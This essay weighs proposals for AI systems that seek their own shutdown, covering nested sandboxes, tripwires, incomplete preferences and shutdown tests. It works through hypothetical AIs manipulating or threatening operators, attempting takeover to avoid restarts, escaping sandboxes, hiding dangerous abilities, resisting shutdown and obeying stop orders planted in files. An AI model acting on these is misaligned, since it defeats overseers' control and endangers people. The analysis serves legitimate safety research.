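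In a short exchange under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, someone asked whether the AI would bully its operators into shutting it down. One reply called this "relatively benign", because people could retry until the AI failed in some other way, but added that the AI might also fail catastrophically on the first try. Another reply was that an AI can bully its operators only if it understands its own situation, which is one of the things a tripwire is meant to detect.

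The best argument for retrying is that small failures should come first. Making an unpleasant picture takes much less ability than threatening a building, so weaker AIs could expose the gaps in an environment before stronger ones exploited them. This works only if capabilities grow gradually and what people learn from small failures carries over to large ones. The slow shutdown shows how the second condition could fail, because owners could test it successfully on picture-making AIs and then abandon it the first time an AI threatened to kill someone.

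Trying again with an AI is useful only if people learn something from the last attempt. Conitzer considers an AI that has managed to shut itself down. It may make sense to continue if its owners learn something new from studying what happened, but if they immediately restart it with a shutdown that is harder to reach, the original failsafe was pointless. Learning matters after manipulation too, because a new version that gains nothing from disturbing pictures may still gain from other tricks, and its owners may take longer to notice them.

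For these reasons, Goldstein and Robinson require too much of a decisive objection. An opponent must rule out every environment to show that the idea is hopeless. But to show that a particular AI is unsafe, an opponent only has to show that its owners can't tell beforehand whether their environment works, and that the first failure could be large.

Vetted AI helpers might narrow that gap in knowledge. A helper that cares only about its own shutdown has no obvious reason to leave loopholes for later AIs, but Conitzer describes a possible one. On some theories of choice, an AI should help similar AIs shut down, because its help is evidence that they would help it. He accepts that this may seem fanciful, and suggests giving AIs the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs.

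### An AI that wants to stay off

Retrying also gives some shutdown-seeking AIs a reason to stop people from building new versions. The commenters who worried that people could switch the AI back on imagined it first disabling everyone who might do so, perhaps by starting a nuclear war. Goldstein and Robinson raise a related danger in a footnote. An AI might regard all its copies, or all similar versions, as itself, and try to destroy the whole world to make sure they all stayed off. Such an AI could regard the new version that people build after a failure as itself, switched back on.

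In response to the fear of a takeover, Goldstein and Robinson say that people would resist one and that, if they noticed it, they could let the AI shut down. Both answers are about an AI that fears a shutdown attempt will fail. For an AI that fears being restarted, the two answers work against each other.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will restart it, so pressing the button now gives it an 80% chance of staying shut down. A takeover has a 50% chance of success and, if it succeeds, would rule out a restart. If people respond to a failed takeover by keeping the AI running, the attempt gives it only a 50% chance of staying shut down, so it presses the button. If they let it shut down, with the same 20% risk of a restart, the attempt gives it a 90% chance (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), so it tries to take over. To deter it, people would have to keep running an AI that had just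 attacked them. Even that would not deter an AI that thought its takeover had more than an 80% chance of success.

The obvious remedy is an AI that wants to stop now and doesn't care what happens later. Another comment on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* lists other goals that training might produce instead. The AI might want its present line of memories never to resume, or it might want its other copies, or even other AIs, to stop as well. The commenter expected an AI with any of these goals to destroy the world in the process of shutting down. Even an AI that only wanted to stop now might build a second AI to switch it off, and nobody would know what the second AI would do afterwards.

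Zhang replied that he did mean a very short-sighted AI. Developers would raise its abilities in small steps, so that it would shut itself down as soon as it could, before developing broader aims. This greatly weakens the worry about restarts. An AI that wants to stop now also has the strongest reason to dislike a slow shutdown, but it has just as strong a reason to dislike a long task and to look for any quicker way to stop.

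## Two nested sandboxes: can the AI be both safe and useful?

If an AI is going to look for a quick way to stop, its makers can provide a harmless one. Conitzer puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and breaking out of it should take just enough ability to start worrying people. The outer one is as hard and slow to escape as its builders can make it. A simple, fast shutdown button sits between them.

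The AI's main goal is to press the button, and its second goal is to help the people it deals with through a narrow channel, such as text messages. It does useful work if it can't leave the inner sandbox and shuts itself down if it can. Conitzer also allows the arrangement used with the safe, where the AI works in exchange for shutdown.

The weak point of the outer sandbox is the channel through which the AI writes to people, because the AI may talk them into changing its environment. Cutting the channel would prevent this, but the AI would then be useful only for testing whether it could escape.

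### An exit that is easier than manipulation

Conitzer concludes that if an AI can manipulate people but can't get out of the inner sandbox, that sandbox is too strong. For every worrying ability, the inner sandbox should have an exit that requires less of that ability than doing harm does. For manipulation, he suggests letting the AI out of the inner sandbox when it solves puzzles about other people's minds. These puzzles should be easier than manipulating the operators.

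Another exit is a public website whose address the AI knows. A single visit to the page shuts the AI down. Conitzer proposes this mainly for an AI that gains free access to the web, but thinks it might deal with manipulation too. An AI dangerously good at manipulating people could surely get one of them to open the page.

This answer improves on the slow shutdown in one respect, because it gives a manipulative AI something harmless to do with its skill. But how hard it is for the AI to exit depends on whom it can talk to. Suppose an AI serves a million customers and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of opening its link. The chance that at least one does is over 99.99%, so the AI will probably shut down before it has done much work. If it deals only with five operators who have orders never to open the link, it has to overcome their resistance, and threatening them may work better than tricking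 them.

The puzzles have a different weakness, because they test insight into other minds and crude manipulation doesn't need much of that. An AI could make disturbing pictures or flood its operators with messages without being able to solve the puzzles. Like the lock on the safe, the puzzles also have to be harder than the assigned work, and one very difficult task can be harder than they are. Slime Mold Time Mold gives an example from the cartoon that inspired Zhang's title, where the creatures may turn on the man who summoned them if his task is harder than killing him.

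Conitzer's version of the goal, shutting down by pressing the button, might help. On a strict reading, the AI doesn't achieve this goal if an operator switches it off, so it has no reason to annoy the operators unless that leads them to open the inner sandbox. But it also has a reason to stop them from switching it off before it has pressed the button.

### Four assumptions

Conitzer sketches an informal theorem to show what the design needs. He describes an AI by a list of its abilities and how strong each one is. For every dangerous list, he assumes that there is a lower one for which all of the following hold:

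- An AI with at least the lower abilities can break out of the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI whose abilities lie between the lower list and the dangerous one, and finish the test before trying anything stronger.
- That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Under these assumptions, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because developers would first test a weaker AI, see it press the button, and stop there. Conitzer admits that the assumptions are strong and offers the theorem mainly to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

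Manipulation makes it hard to guarantee that a weaker AI can always escape the inner sandbox. If making disturbing pictures counts as dangerous, an AI that can barely draw must already be able to escape, and such an AI won't be much use. If only serious manipulation counts, the AI can be more useful, but the theorem no longer covers milder manipulation.

It also casts doubt on the assumption that the AI presses the button at once. An AI that could solve the puzzles might find it quicker to frighten an operator into letting it out. If one model is far more persuasive than the last, its developers may never test one whose persuasiveness falls in between.

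Conitzer also asks whether one could prove the weaker claim that adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods never makes an AI less safe. He sees one obstacle to such a proof, which is that the failsafe might stop an escaped AI that would, by luck, have turned out to be good for people. Manipulation seems a more serious obstacle, because an AI that only wanted to be helpful would have no reason to frighten its operators, and a stronger desire to be shut down could give it one.

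### Looking for the exit instead of working

An AI with this goal might spend all its time trying to get out. Conitzer can imagine a current language model doing so, but he thinks designers could make it rational for the AI to give up after a short search and work on its task.

In an invented example, the AI values shutdown as much as 1,000 hours of useful work, so it keeps searching for an exit while the next hour has more than a 0.1% chance of success. It initially gives itself a 50% chance of being able to find one. If an AI that is able to find an exit has a 90% chance of doing so each hour, it gives up after three failed hours, and if the chance is 10%, it gives up after 44. An AI that valued shutdown above any amount of work would never give up, so shutdown can be its main goal only if it is worth a large but finite amount of work.

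Conitzer recommends exits that an AI either finds right away or never finds, because people might otherwise come to depend on an AI that had worked well for a long time, and then lose it when it finally got out. Going back to an older model might not help, because if the AI had got out by using a widely publicised discovery, the older model might be able to use it too.

Dependence also weakens the promise of shutdown in exchange for work, because the more useful the AI is, the less its owners will want to switch it off. They could avoid this problem by shutting down one copy after each task and starting another. That should satisfy an AI that wants to stop now and doesn't care about restarts, but not one that wants all its copies to stay off.

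Conitzer also worries that operators may keep strengthening the inner sandbox when an AI keeps shutting itself down instead of working, and that competition between companies may push them to take bigger risks. Strengthening the inner sandbox also makes manipulation more attractive. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of solving the puzzles and a 40% chance of bullying its operators into letting it out. It will try the puzzles. But if the operators make the puzzles so hard that its chance of solving them falls to 20%, bullying becomes the better option.

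### The safety tax and the two-step method

Goldstein and Robinson suggest thinking of manipulation as a *safety tax*, the usefulness that people give up to make an AI safer. Having no AI would be safest, so some tax is unavoidable. But a high tax is itself dangerous, because some firms will avoid it by building AIs without the safety measure, and even a few such AIs could create serious risks.

Goldstein and Robinson propose avoiding the tax by separating development from deployment. Developers would first build shutdown-seeking AIs and use them to check whether the development process is safe. After thorough checks, they would use the same process to build and deploy AIs with other final goals, such as making paperclips. The deployed AIs would not want to be switched off, so they would have no reason to manipulate users into switching them off.

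Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the deployed AIs no longer act as tripwires. This is a large concession, since elsewhere in the paper they call the monitoring of released AIs perhaps the biggest advantage of their proposal. It is also unclear how much we would learn from the tests. If a training run produces a shutdown-seeker that can hack, a similar run with another goal will probably produce an AI that can hack too, which is useful to know. But an AI that wants paperclips, unlike a shutdown-seeker, may have a reason to hide a dangerous ability.

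A discussion under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* raises a more basic doubt about whether developers would need to bargain with the AI at all. If they can reliably make it want to shut down, they can presumably use the same tools to make it want to do the task. Zhang replied that wanting to shut down at once, without elaborate schemes, may be an unusually easy goal to instil.

The same commenter had argued that an AI might refuse on principle to work under the threat of being kept running. Zhang answered that the AI could want to do the task for its own sake, only less than it wants to shut down, and might even be made glad that it exists. An AI like that, or one with Conitzer's secondary goal, wouldn't work only because of a threat. The commenter objected that each addition assumed more control over the AI's goals, until giving the AI those goals was as hard as the problem the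 proposal was meant to avoid. That objection seems right about making an AI glad that it exists. Giving it a secondary goal of being helpful requires less control, since developers already try to make their models helpful.

### Tripwires that current models would set off

Goldstein and Robinson gave internet use and hacking as examples of abilities that AIs might develop later. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) describes AI agents that could already click, type and search on a user's computer. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested in October 2026 do software tasks by issuing commands, and if the computer is online, a single command can fetch a web page. Any leading model of 2026 that wanted to shut down could do so at once if its shutdown protocol were on an ordinary website.

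Hacking tripwires have the same problem. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* cites work from 2023 on language-model agents that could find passwords in a computer's files. If finding a password were enough to open the safe, it wouldn't have kept even those agents working. A harder lock would keep a stronger AI working, but an AI that could open it might already be able to do serious damage elsewhere.

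Developers could replace these tripwires with ones that depend on what the agent is permitted to do. For example, an agent that needs the web for its work could have a browser that blocks the shutdown page, so it would have to get around the block to reach the page. The tripwire would then detect an AI that can escape its restrictions, which is closer to what people now fear than web access is. But developers would have to keep updating the tripwire as they gave their agents more freedom.

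### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley starts instead from a theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown. In it, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The chance of a press might be 10% if the agent leaves the button alone, 5% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The choice affects only this chance. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will try to cause it, and an agent that prefers the outcome without one will try to prevent it.

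The proof needs six conditions. Five are modest requirements of consistency and foresight, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The sixth is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button. Developers could try to train it to be averse to tampering, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that the aversion was strong and general enough. A shutdown-seeker can also get the button pressed by finishing its work, so the theorem doesn't settle whether it will manipulate people.

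A second theorem shows why it is hard to build an agent that doesn't care about the button. Suppose an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can discover from zero to five in either a short life or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If its preferences are transitive and *complete*, meaning that it can rank any two options or count them as equal, it can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In at least 30, it prefers one life to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

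In his 2025 paper, Thornley remarks that agents that seek shutdown are "unlikely to be of much use", though he cites Goldstein and Robinson for the opposing view. He proposes instead to train agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they have preferences between lives of the same length but none between a shorter life and a longer one, however good or bad either is. People have milder gaps in their preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

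Thornley argues that such an agent won't sacrifice anything it values to change how long it is likely to run. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of staying on to make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of staying on to make two. An ordinary maximiser resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none if it is shut down early, and three instead of two if it stays on, so it allows shutdown.

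The proposal also uses this reasoning to deal with manipulation aimed at causing shutdown. If frightening people takes time away from making paperclips, the agent makes fewer paperclips in a life of any given length, so it won't frighten people to get itself switched off. It might still frighten them to get more wire, because the proposal only removes the agent's interest in when it shuts down.

These agents can also plan ahead. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 now or $3 one step later. If it gives equal weight to being switched off before the later payment and to staying on, it waits for the $3. But it ignores how likely each outcome is, so it would also wait if it were almost certain to be switched off first.

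### The price of not caring

Thorstad argues that this alternative has a high safety tax of its own. He discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 to collect coins in small grid worlds. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about run length chooses at random between short and long runs, however many coins the long run offers.

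Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they will be better off if they haven't paid. This person overlooks the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by arguing that the reasoning fails for the taxpayer because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no such preference between a longer life and a shorter one.

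This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's complaint is about its usefulness. The people who want the coins prefer the longer run, and their agent won't make any effort to get it. They lose little if they can simply leave the agent running, but they could lose a great deal if only the agent can keep itself running, for example by repairing a fault. A shutdown-seeker in the same position would be worse, because it would want the fault to shut it down.

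Thorstad's own definition of the shutdown problem requires an agent to shut down on request, not try to prevent requests, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. A shutdown-seeker should easily meet the first two conditions, so it can fail only by being useless. But the definition doesn't forbid causing requests, so an agent could do its work competently, then threaten people to get a request sooner, and still satisfy it.

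### No test of a shutdown-seeker

No published experiment seems to have given an AI the goal of being shut down and measured whether it manipulated people. Biyani and colleagues list Goldstein and Robinson's proposal among possible solutions to the shutdown problem, but they test ordinary models and measure only what happens after a shutdown request arrives. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would pass as fully compliant. An agent that manipulated its operator into requesting shutdown would pass too.

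One of their side experiments does bear on usefulness. They hid stop orders in files and query results that models read during their tasks, and gave the models no way to check who sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. A shutdown-seeker would want to obey a forged order if doing so really shut it down. Anyone who could show it such an order could stop its work, and anyone who could offer it an easier shutdown than its owners did could put it to work for themselves.

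Biyani and colleagues suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when a shutdown request is sent. They are concerned with agents that try to prevent such requests, but the same setup would work for an agent told to get itself shut down. Researchers could make its assigned work harder in stages and record when it started using tricks or threats.
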